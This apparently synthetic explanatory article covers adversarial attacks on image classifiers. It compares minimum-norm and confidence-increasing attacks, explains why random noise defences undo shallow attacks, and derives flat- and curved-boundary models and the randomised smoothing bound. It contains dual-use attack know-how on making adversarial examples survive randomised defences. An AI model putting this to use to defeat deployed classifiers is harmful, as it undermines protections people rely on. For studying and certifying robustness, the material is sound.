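# Confident adversarial examples against randomised classifiers

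## Two goals an attacker can have, and what a randomised classifier does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The familiar examples are photographs. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a picture of a king penguin that a standard neural network labels a chihuahua after pixel changes too faint to see. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness.

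Some defences against adversarial examples add random noise to the input, or shift or rescale it at random, before the classifier assigns a label. This often disrupts the attacker's carefully fitted alteration and restores the correct label, but how often depends a good deal on the attacker's goal. Some attackers stop at the first wrong label. Others continue until the classifier is confidently wrong or the alteration reaches the size limit they have set, and noise undoes their work much less often.

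### Scores, boundaries and distances

An image classifier takes an input $x$, a list of pixel intensities usually running from 0 to 1, and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier's label is the class with the largest softmax probability, and that probability is its confidence. This confidence is only a number the network outputs, and a network under attack can be 99.9% confident and wrong. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A class whose logit is 2 higher than a rival's is about 7 times as probable as the rival, and this ratio grows to about 485 million when the difference is 20.

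The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the top logit, and an attacker who wants a wrong label has to push the input across it. The depth of an adversarial example is its distance from the boundary it has crossed. Depth is a distance between inputs and confidence is a property of the output, so neither strictly determines the other, but they tend to rise together. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from ordinary test images to their adversarial versions, using 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The logit of the wrong class changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9.

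Two measures of distance are common in this subject. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1, the alteration measures 0.1 in L∞ and 2.8 in L2. Turning one pixel from black to white measures 1 in both. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make in the chosen norm. A typical budget is 8/255 in L∞, which lets each pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

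### The two problems

Let $y$ be the correct label and $\delta$ the alteration. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, set out two separate problems that an attacker might solve. One asks for the smallest alteration that produces any wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j F(x+\delta)_j \neq y$$

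The other fixes the size in advance and asks for the worst possible error:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

In both problems, $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log F(x+\delta)_y$, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. An attack on the first problem is called a minimum-norm attack, and an attack on the second is called a fixed-budget attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, uses the same division and traces it to a single trade-off, in which a more confident error generally requires a larger alteration.

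The solution of the minimum-norm problem lies at the decision boundary. If it lay any further past the boundary, the attacker could make the alteration slightly smaller and still get a wrong label. The algorithm that Rony and colleagues propose adjusts the permitted distance from the original image at each step, shrinking it by 5% if the current image's label is already wrong and enlarging it by 5% if the label is still right. The search therefore ends up crossing the boundary repeatedly, and it returns the misclassified image it found closest to the original.

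The minimum-norm problem is the harder of the two to solve. An attacker can easily enforce a limit on size by shrinking any alteration that exceeds it, but has no comparable operation for moving an image to the nearest point with a wrong label.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner's answer to that difficulty was to drop the constraint on the label and put a penalty in its place. Their L2 attack, in the version that accepts any wrong label, minimises

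$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c\cdot \max\Big(Z(x')_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z(x')_i,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

over altered images $x'$. The first term is the squared size of the alteration. Inside the second is the lead of the correct class over its best rival, which is positive while the label is right, zero at the boundary and negative once the label is wrong. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. With $c$ too small the label never changes, and with $c$ too large the alteration grows bigger than it need be, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works. The best value differs greatly from image to image: on MNIST, Rony and colleagues found it anywhere between $2^{-11}$ and $2^{5}$. A change of variables, $x'=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without further checks.

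The logit margin κ determines where the search ends. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 on the original image. With κ = 0, the second term falls from 10 to 0 as the image approaches the boundary, and the outer maximum keeps it at 0 beyond that. Moving further past the boundary would only increase the size term, so the search ends almost exactly at a tie. With κ = 20, the second term keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 20, and the search ends near that point. If the lead changes at a steady rate along the path, the attacker now needs three times the alteration, and two thirds of it lies beyond the boundary.

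Even at κ = 20, the attack is still a search for the smallest alteration that gives the wrong class a lead of 20, and the formula contains no budget. A lead of that size can be very large on one network and small on another. Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one hardened by defensive distillation, a method that retrains a network on another network's softened outputs.

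### Projected gradient descent, and when to stop it

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to attack the fixed-budget problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its L∞ form as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel by the same small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit in four steps, and later steps can only adjust the perturbation within the limit.

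PGD's update rule does not use the label the classifier currently gives, so unless it is stopped, PGD keeps raising the loss long after the label has become wrong. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss over many runs from random starting points and found that it rose steadily, then levelled off after a small number of steps. The final loss varied little between runs on the same image, but it was much lower on networks trained to resist attack, so running PGD to the end does not guarantee any particular confidence.

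An attacker can also check the label and stop as soon as it is wrong. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) makes the stopping point adjustable. Its version of PGD takes at most $K$ steps, and at most τ of them can come after the label first turns wrong. Setting τ = 0 stops the attack at the first wrong label, and setting τ = $K$ gives ordinary PGD. Zhang and colleagues compared these two settings on a small network that separated two classes of CIFAR-10 images. After 20 full steps, the network's internal representations of the altered images from the two classes were badly mixed together, but they mostly stayed apart when the attack stopped at the first wrong label. Zhang and colleagues wanted the early-stopped examples for training because a network has trouble learning from images that are far inside another class's region.

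Another reason to stop early is to keep the change as hard to see as possible, and *PGD-Imp* (2024) describes a variant that stops just past the boundary for this purpose. Stopping early can also save time, which need not make the attack shallower. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) end a run when it starts to cycle, and they obtain exactly the same estimate of robustness as with the full run.

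If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, stopping at the first wrong label does not lower the attack's score, because a barely wrong answer and a confidently wrong one each count as one success. The difference affects the score only if something disturbs the input or the classifier after the attacker has finished.

### Confidence, target and budget

The attacker chooses whether to accept any wrong label or require a particular one, how confident the error must be, and how much of the budget to spend. These three choices are easy to confuse, but each can vary independently of the others.

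Carlini and Wagner's main attacks require a particular wrong label but set κ to 0, so the classifier assigns that label by only a tiny margin. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, accepts any wrong label and pushes the loss as high as possible. An experiment that compares these two attacks therefore varies the target, the confidence and the rule about perturbation size at once, and a difference in the results cannot by itself show which of them mattered.

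Using the whole budget does not ensure a confident error, or any error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that moves every pixel by the full ε. When Xie and colleagues used it against the Inception-v3 network with a budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the network still labelled 33% of the images correctly. An attacker can also go past the boundary without optimising for confidence. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 and then multiplied the finished alteration by a factor of one or more.

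A confidence-increasing attack is any attack that continues after first producing a wrong label in order to raise the classifier's confidence in the error, either by requiring a margin κ or by using the full budget. The term covers both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### How the distinction arose

The case for confident attacks came first from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues considered a detector that flags a file or an email when a score $g(x)$ reaches zero. An attacker can evade it by bringing the score just below zero, but the defender can catch this attack by lowering the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore argued that a sensible attacker would make the score as low as possible within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. This is the fixed-budget problem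 in older notation, and their algorithm was already a projected gradient method.

Their demonstration on handwritten digits shows both stopping points. They attacked a linear classifier that distinguished "3" from "7". Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, up to a limit of 5,000 for the whole attack. One picture shows the altered "3" when the classifier first labelled it a "7", and another shows it after 500 steps, when the attack had reached the limit.

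*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces minimum-norm attacks on deep networks to an attempt by Szegedy and colleagues to find out what features a network had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the object or background to change in a meaningful way. The changes were almost invisible, and this surprising result made adversarial examples famous. Biggio and Roli think it also led to the misconception that an adversarial example should be as small a change as possible. They hold that minimal changes are suitable for studying a network's sensitivity, but that a security test should assume an attacker who wants the most confident error the budget allows.

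Carlini and Wagner's κ connects the two traditions, because their attack starts from the smallest-change problem but also lets the attacker require a confidence margin. Apart from the floor at −κ, the penalty uses the same difference between the correct class and its best rival as the attacker's goal in *Wild Patterns*, with the sign reversed. To test how confidence affects transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, computed adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The share that still worked rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Reaching that level against a defensively distilled network took κ = 40. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) treats this advantage as already widely accepted and uses maximum-confidence attacks in its experiments for that reason.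 Transfer to another network and survival under noise are different tests, but both require the wrong label to persist under a classifier that differs somewhat from the one the attacker worked on.

Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) point out in *HO-FMN* that minimum-norm attacks let a tester report robustness as a function of the budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives one point at a time. If a tester knows the smallest successful alteration for every test image, the attack's success rate at any ε is the share of images for which that alteration is no larger than ε. When the classifier is deterministic, the full list of smallest alterations therefore contains the whole curve. Biggio and Roli's objection that minimal examples support conclusions only about an average level of perturbation seems too harsh in that case. Deriving the curve from the list assumes that an input that fools the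 classifier once will fool it again.

### What a randomised classifier does

A randomised classifier breaks that assumption. Its output depends on fresh random draws, so the same image can receive different labels on different runs. According to *Faults That Fortify* (2026), designers have put the randomness in three places: the input, the network's intermediate features, and its parameters. Randomising the input is the least intrusive because it can work with an existing network without retraining.

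The simplest method is additive noise. The system draws an independent random number for every pixel, usually from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that pixel before classifying the image. A larger σ disturbs the attacker's alteration more, but it also damages the picture, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Random resizing and padding shift the parts of a picture but leave it recognisable. Xie and colleagues take an image 299 pixels square, enlarge it to a random size between 299 and 330, and place it at a random position on a blank square of 331. That gives 12,528 possible arrangements. The effect on ordinary images was small. Across four networks, between 97.3% and 99.3% of the images labelled correctly without randomisation were still labelled correctly with it.

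Random cropping is more drastic. Guo and colleagues cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels, each about a sixth of the picture, from a 224 by 224 image. They enlarged each square to full size and averaged the network's predictions over all 30. They also tried deleting each pixel with probability one half and rebuilding a smooth image from the rest.

In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example against the plain classifier, then submits it to the randomised one. In a noise-aware attack, the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draws the classifier will use, and takes this distribution into account, for instance by averaging the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

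It also matters how many draws stand behind each answer. Xie and colleagues' defence classifies an image under a single random arrangement. A majority vote instead classifies many noisy copies and returns the commonest label. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the rule for $N$ copies, which, with $\eta_k$ for the noise in copy $k$ and $f$ for the plain classifier's label, reads

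$$g(x)\approx\arg\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x+\eta_k)=c\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when copy $k$ receives label $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $c$. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017) applies a similar idea to a small cube around the input. It is based on the observation that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary, so much of the surrounding cube still belongs to the correct class.

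Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the single predictions have. Suppose a single noisy prediction on an adversarial example gives the correct label 60% of the time and one particular wrong label the rest of the time. A vote over 101 noisy copies then gives the correct label about 98% of the time. If the attacker moves the example deeper into the wrong class's region, so that the 60% falls to 40%, the vote is correct only about 2% of the time. A modest gain in depth can therefore look minor against a classifier that makes one noisy prediction and decisive against one that votes.

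Some voting schemes can also decline to answer. The prediction procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) abstains unless one class is clearly ahead, which limits the chance of returning a label other than the true majority choice. An attacker who cannot win the vote can still try to split it almost evenly, so that the system abstains most of the time.

Averaging softmax values, as Guo and colleagues do over their crops, favours confident attacks more than voting does. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies of the input. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 55% on two copies and 1% on the third. The correct class wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is only 37%, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

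## Theory: why noise undoes an attack that stops at the boundary

Whether noise restores the correct label depends mostly on two lengths, the depth of the adversarial example and the standard deviation of the noise. The relation is simplest for a classifier with two classes and a flat decision boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). Real boundaries are not flat, so this simple model makes some wrong predictions, which are as informative as its correct ones.

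### A flat boundary

Let the adversarial example lie at depth $m$ beyond the boundary, and let $n$ be the arrow of length one that points from the boundary straight into the wrong class's region. The defence adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Most of this noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, which cannot change the label. Only the part along $n$ counts. It equals $\sum_i n_i\eta_i$, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\sum_i n_i^2=\sigma^2$. The noisy image therefore sits at depth $m+n\cdot\eta$, and it keeps the wrong label whenever that number is positive:

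$$P(\text{wrong label})=P(n\cdot\eta>-m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $\Phi(1)$ is 84.1% and $\Phi(2)$ is 97.7%. A negative $m$ means the image has not yet reached the boundary.

In this example, a clean image lies 0.5 from the boundary in L2, the noise has σ = 0.25, and an attacker with a budget of 1.0 moves the image straight towards the boundary. The table gives the chance of a wrong label for several sizes of alteration. The last column gives this chance for a majority vote over 11 independent draws, which is wrong when at least six draws give the wrong label.

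| Size of alteration | Depth | Wrong on one draw | Wrong after a vote over 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | −0.5 | 2.3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 34.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 (minimum-norm attack) | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 99.6% |
| 1.0 (full budget) | 0.5 | 97.7% | over 99.999% |

The minimum-norm attack changes the image by 0.5, which only just reaches the boundary, and succeeds on half the noise draws. The full-budget attack succeeds on 97.7%, so its wrong label is exactly as stable as the clean image's correct label. The first 0.25 beyond the boundary adds 34 percentage points to the success rate, and the next 0.25 adds fewer than 14. A change of 0.4 does not fool the plain classifier, but it fools the noisy one on about a third of the draws.

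An alteration of a given size goes less far past the boundary when it is not perpendicular to it. At 30 degrees off the perpendicular, an alteration of size 1.0 ends only 0.37 past the boundary, and the success rate drops to 93%.

With a flat boundary, any depth above zero makes each draw more likely than not to give the wrong label, so voting helps the attacker. At depth σ, a vote over 11 draws raises the attacker's success rate from 84.1% to 99.6%. Even at depth 0.01, where a single draw gives the wrong label 51.6% of the time, a vote over 10,000 draws gives it 99.9% of the time. In the limit of many draws, the vote returns the plain classifier's label for every input not exactly on the boundary, so it offers no protection. The argument requires only that the noise be symmetric about zero, so it also applies to uniform noise.

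The shape of the noise matters only through its spread across the boundary. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, analyse Gaussian noise that can have different variances at different pixels and be correlated between them. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, $\sqrt{n^{\top}\Sigma n}$, the standard deviation along $n$, replaces σ. Noise with no component along $n$ can be very strong and still never undo the attack.

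### Why clean images withstand the same noise

The number of pixels does not appear in $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of $0.25\sqrt{3072}$, or about 13.9, which is nearly 14 times the attacker's whole budget. Yet the noise rarely moves the full-budget example back across the boundary, because it spreads over 3,072 directions and only one of them leads back.

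*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula in reverse. If a classifier with a flat boundary misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies of a clean image, the boundary must be $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from that image. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% puts the boundary 0.23 away in any number of dimensions. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the clean image in three dimensions but 5.54 away in 3,072, where the nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is.

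Dimension does matter if one fixes the total length $R$ of the noise instead of its size per pixel. Each of $d$ pixels then gets about $R/\sqrt{d}$, and the probability becomes roughly $\Phi(m\sqrt{d}/R)$. For a clean image, where $m$ is negative, this probability shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a result of this kind and test it on networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes. They gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random alterations, up to five times as long as the smallest adversarial one they had found. In the typical network, only 2.6% of the vulnerable test images changed label at least once.

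At the boundary $m$ is zero, so half the noise draws fall on each side, whatever the dimension or the strength of the noise. Noise too weak to change the classification of a clean image can therefore still undo a minimum-norm attack.

### Where the flat model fails

With a flat boundary, an adversarial example recovers its correct label with probability $1-\Phi(m/\sigma)$, which never exceeds one half. Experiments have found much higher rates. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, restored accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to about 85%, and *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* describes adversarial digits for which most of 10,000 nearby points had the correct label. If the boundary were flat, such a majority would be almost impossible unless the examples lay exactly on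 the boundary.

According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), the flat model also cannot fully explain how vulnerable deep networks are to universal perturbations, which are single alterations that change the labels of many different images. The paper attributes much of the remaining vulnerability to the boundary's curvature.

Curvature can explain the high recovery rates as well. Suppose the boundary bends around the wrong class's region, so that the correct class's region partly surrounds the adversarial example. A sideways move now matters, because the boundary there is no longer where the flat model puts it. Let $u_1,\dots,u_{d-1}$ be the sideways components of the noise and $b_1,\dots,b_{d-1}$ the curvatures in those directions, where a curvature is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle. To second order, the wrong label survives if

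$$m+n\cdot\eta \;>\; \tfrac12\sum_i b_i u_i^2$$

Each $u_i^2$ averages σ². If $B$ is the sum of all the curvatures, the right-hand side averages $\sigma^2B/2$. When many small curvatures make up the sum, it also stays close to that average from draw to draw, and so

$$P(\text{wrong label})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\sigma^2B/2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The noise effectively moves the boundary $\sigma^2B/2$ deeper into the wrong class's region. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) contains a more general form of this correction, in which Gaussian noise changes the average value of a smooth function by about $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

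Very little curvature is needed. In the worked example, $B=8$ shifts the boundary by 0.25. Dividing $B$ among 3,071 sideways directions gives each a curvature of 0.0026, that of a circle of radius 384. The clean image is only 0.5 from the boundary, so an ordinary picture of the region would not show the bend. But the minimum-norm attack now succeeds on 15.9% of single draws, down from 50%, and the noise recovers the correct label on the other 84.1%. A vote over 11 draws cuts the attack's success rate to 0.4%. The full-budget example has an effective depth of 0.25 and still fools the classifier on 84.1% of single draws and 99.6% of votes. Voting now helps the defender, but only against examples less than 0.25 deep.

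*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that results for flat boundaries carry over to curved ones if the curvature multiplied by the distance to the boundary is below a strict limit, which is proportional to $1/d$ for fully random noise. With the paper's constants, a boundary 0.5 away in 3,072 dimensions would need a radius of curvature of at least 7,680. The boundary in the example is 20 times too curved to qualify. The paper also plots two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of real networks, and these look almost straight except where the regions of several classes meet. Such slices cannot rule out a bend that matters only when its effects add up over thousands of directions.

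A narrow region has the same effect without any smooth bending. Suppose the wrong class's region extends only 2σ to either side of the example in each of $k$ sideways directions. Noise stays within those limits in any one direction 95.4% of the time, so an example at the boundary keeps its wrong label with probability $\tfrac12(0.954)^k$. This probability is 31% for ten directions and about 5% for fifty.

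### Evidence for curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary directly in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. They found the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two networks and computed the curvature there in every direction. It was close to zero in most directions and skewed negative in the rest, so the average was negative as seen from the clean image.

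From an adversarial example just across the boundary, the average curvature is positive. The sign changes, as expected, because the same surface is viewed from its other side, and both measurements describe a wrong-class region that bulges towards the clean image. The earlier version of the work, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), uses this asymmetry to guess the original label of an altered image. It estimates the average curvature from random directions and picks the class towards which the curvature is most positive. For images altered by DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, this recovered the correct label 92% of the time on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. Curvature was less reliable for detecting whether an image had been altered when the alterations were two or five times as large, as expected if the bend is a local feature of the boundary.

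Distances to the boundary also support this. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) found that a small step in nearly every direction from a typical minimum-norm example led back to the correct class. If the boundary were flat, at most half of all random directions would lead back.

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) provides a harder test of the flat model, because its adversarial examples come from a fixed-budget attack and are not shallow. The attack was PGD on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The adversarial images were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for the clean images. Noise consistently pushed the scores of the adversarial images towards the correct class, but had no preferred direction on clean images. Depth alone does not explain this, because it would make the adversarial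 images the more stable of the two. Roth and colleagues describe the adversarial example as lying in a cone surrounded by the correct class.

But noise alone did not generally restore the label in their experiment. As the noise grew stronger, the average probability of the correct class rose faster than that of any other rival, but it never became the highest. The curved model predicts roughly this for a deep example. In that model, the noise moves the boundary towards the example, but not far enough to pass it.

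Dziedzic and Krishnan also give evidence from second derivatives. On 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the input were about ten times as high for adversarial images as for the originals. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the function bends in one direction, so this indicates that small disturbances can change the prediction quickly.

However, it is weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary. If the classifier gives the correct class probability $p$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is $p(1-p)$ times a constant, which is 25 times as high at a tie as at 99% confidence. A tenfold rise could therefore come from the softmax alone, because the adversarial images are closer to a tie. The curvature measurements of the *Empirical study* avoid this problem because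 they are divided by the gradient and use only directions along the boundary.

The flat model still works well when starting from clean images. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images on their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the two values were close to the flat-boundary relation. In one CIFAR-10 case, PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159 where the relation predicted 0.081, and in one ImageNet case, at 0.189 where it predicted 0.246.

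The boundary's curvature must vary from place to place to produce these results. If it were the same everywhere, with $B=8$ and a clean image 0.5 away, the curved formula would give an error rate of at most 0.23% at any strength of noise, below the 1% that Ford and colleagues observed. Probably an attack that searches for the nearest wrong label tends to end on a bulge, while noise around a clean image samples the boundary more broadly.

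### From confidence to depth

An attacker who asks for a logit margin κ is asking for a difference in scores, but the noise formula needs a distance. The link between them is how fast the scores can change. Let $g(x)$ be the wrong class's lead over the runner-up, and suppose that $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz. This means that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes $g$ by at most $Lr$. The lead is at least κ at the adversarial example and zero at the boundary, so

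$$\kappa\;\le\;L\cdot\text{depth}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \text{depth}\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa}{L}$$

If the lead can change by at most 40 per unit of distance, κ = 20 guarantees a depth of at least 0.5. This limit, $L$, need only hold between the example and the boundary. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) builds on a theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko, who used the gradient of such a lead within a ball around the input to bound the input's distance from a change of label. The paper adds a version that uses second derivatives to account for how the gradient changes across the ball.

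The inequality gives only a lower bound on depth, so an example with a small lead may still be deep if the scores change slowly around it. If $L$ is a worst-case value for a whole network, it can be so large that the guarantee is useless. With $L=1000$, for example, κ = 20 ensures a depth of only 0.02.

A guaranteed depth of 0.5 also does not guarantee the 97.7% success rate of the flat model. It means that every point within 0.5 of the example has the wrong label. Noise with σ = 0.25 carries a CIFAR-10 image about 13.9 away, far outside that ball, and the boundary may have bent round by then. What does give a guarantee is a large average lead under noise. If $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz everywhere and its average over the noise is $\bar g>0$, a standard inequality for Gaussian variables limits the chance of losing the wrong label to

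$$P\big(g(x'+\eta)\le 0\big)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar g^{\,2}}{2L^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x'$ is the adversarial example. With an average lead of 20, $L=40$ and σ = 0.25, the chance is at most 13.5%. An attack on the plain classifier raises $g(x')$, and curvature can make $\bar g$ much smaller than that. Noise-aware attacks can work on the average directly.

### Why κ is not comparable between networks

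Multiplying all the logits of a network by ten leaves every label and the boundary unchanged, but makes every lead, and $L$, ten times as large. If the lead on the original network grows by exactly 40 per unit of distance beyond a flat boundary, an attack with κ = 20 stops at depth 0.5 and survives 97.7% of draws at σ = 0.25. On the rescaled network, the same κ stops the attack at depth 0.05, where it survives only 58%. The two networks make identical predictions, with and without noise, but an experimenter who reported only κ would conclude that the rescaled network was much easier to protect.

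Differences this large occur in practice, for example between Carlini and Wagner's ordinary and distilled networks. Softmax confidence has the same defect, since multiplying the logits by ten also pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Dividing the lead by the length of its gradient, $g(x')/\|\nabla g(x')\|$, gives a fairer comparison because the scale of the logits cancels. The result equals the depth for a linear classifier but only estimates it for a deep network. The estimate is poor where the gradient is close to zero.

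Even on a single network, κ need not determine the final confidence. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried κ values of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and also varied the strength of the attack. The average confidence in the wrong label was highest overall at about κ = 1,000, but κ = 10 was enough to bring it to almost 100% when the attack was very strong. A lead of 10 over a single rival already gives a softmax probability above 99.99%, so a larger lead can barely raise it.

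### What the geometry of a real network leaves open

The formulas need the depth and the total curvature as inputs, and nobody can measure either exactly in a large network. Searches such as PGD and DeepFool find a point across the boundary, but it may not be the nearest one. Estimating $B$ is difficult because tiny errors in each of thousands of directions can change the sum completely.

Going further past the boundary does not always take an attack deeper into the wrong-class region. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, the straight path from a clean image to its adversarial version crossed the boundary on average 43% of the way along. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ alteration of 8/255 measures at most 1.74 in L2, so the attack travelled up to about 1.0 beyond the crossing, but it ended only 0.37 from the nearest boundary. If a wrong-class region has a boundary on its far side,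 an attack that goes past the middle gets closer to that boundary and becomes less stable. If the region in the worked example were a flat slab 0.5 thick, the most stable point would be its middle, at depth 0.25, where a wrong label survives 68% of noise draws. The full-budget attack would continue to the far boundary, where the wrong label would survive only 48%.

With more than two classes, noise may also move an example from the wrong class's region into a third class's, which changes the label without correcting it. There is some reason to expect noise to restore the correct label more often than it produces any other new label, because Roth and colleagues found that an adversarial image was typically about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the data. How often the correct label returns, and how quickly that rate falls as an attack becomes more confident, depend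 on the network and must be measured.

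## Theory: how much success a given budget can buy

The fraction of noisy copies of a clean image that a network labels correctly limits how successful any attack on that image can be within a given L2 budget. This fraction is easy to measure, and the limit holds whatever the shape of the decision boundary, which nobody can map exactly for a large network.

### The randomised smoothing bound

A majority vote over infinitely many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise, is a deterministic classifier. Researchers use this construction, called randomised smoothing, to prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the vote. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the first proofs used inequalities from differential privacy and gave weaker guarantees than they could have. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness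 via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the strongest guarantee that can be proved from the noise probabilities alone.

Suppose the classifier $f$ gives the correct label $y$ to noisy copies of the clean image $x$ with probability $p$. Then for every alteration δ of L2 length at most ε,

$$P\big(f(x+\delta+\eta)=y\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

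The bound assumes nothing about $f$, which may have any architecture, any number of classes and a boundary of any shape.

The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. Let $A$ be the set of images that $f$ labels correctly. Noise around the clean image lands in $A$ with probability $p$, and the alteration moves the centre of this noise by δ. At any point $z$, the density of the moved noise divided by the density of the original noise is

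$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of δ. The defender therefore loses most if $A$ contains all the points where the ratio is low and none where it is high, which makes $A$ a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other set of probability $p$ is at least as good for the defender, because swapping part of it for a part of the half-space that is equally probable under the original noise never raises its probability under the moved noise. The half-space has probability $p$ under the original noise, so its boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the clean image. The attack reduces this distance to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|$, and dividing by σ gives the bound. The same argument proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which gives the best test between two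 hypotheses.

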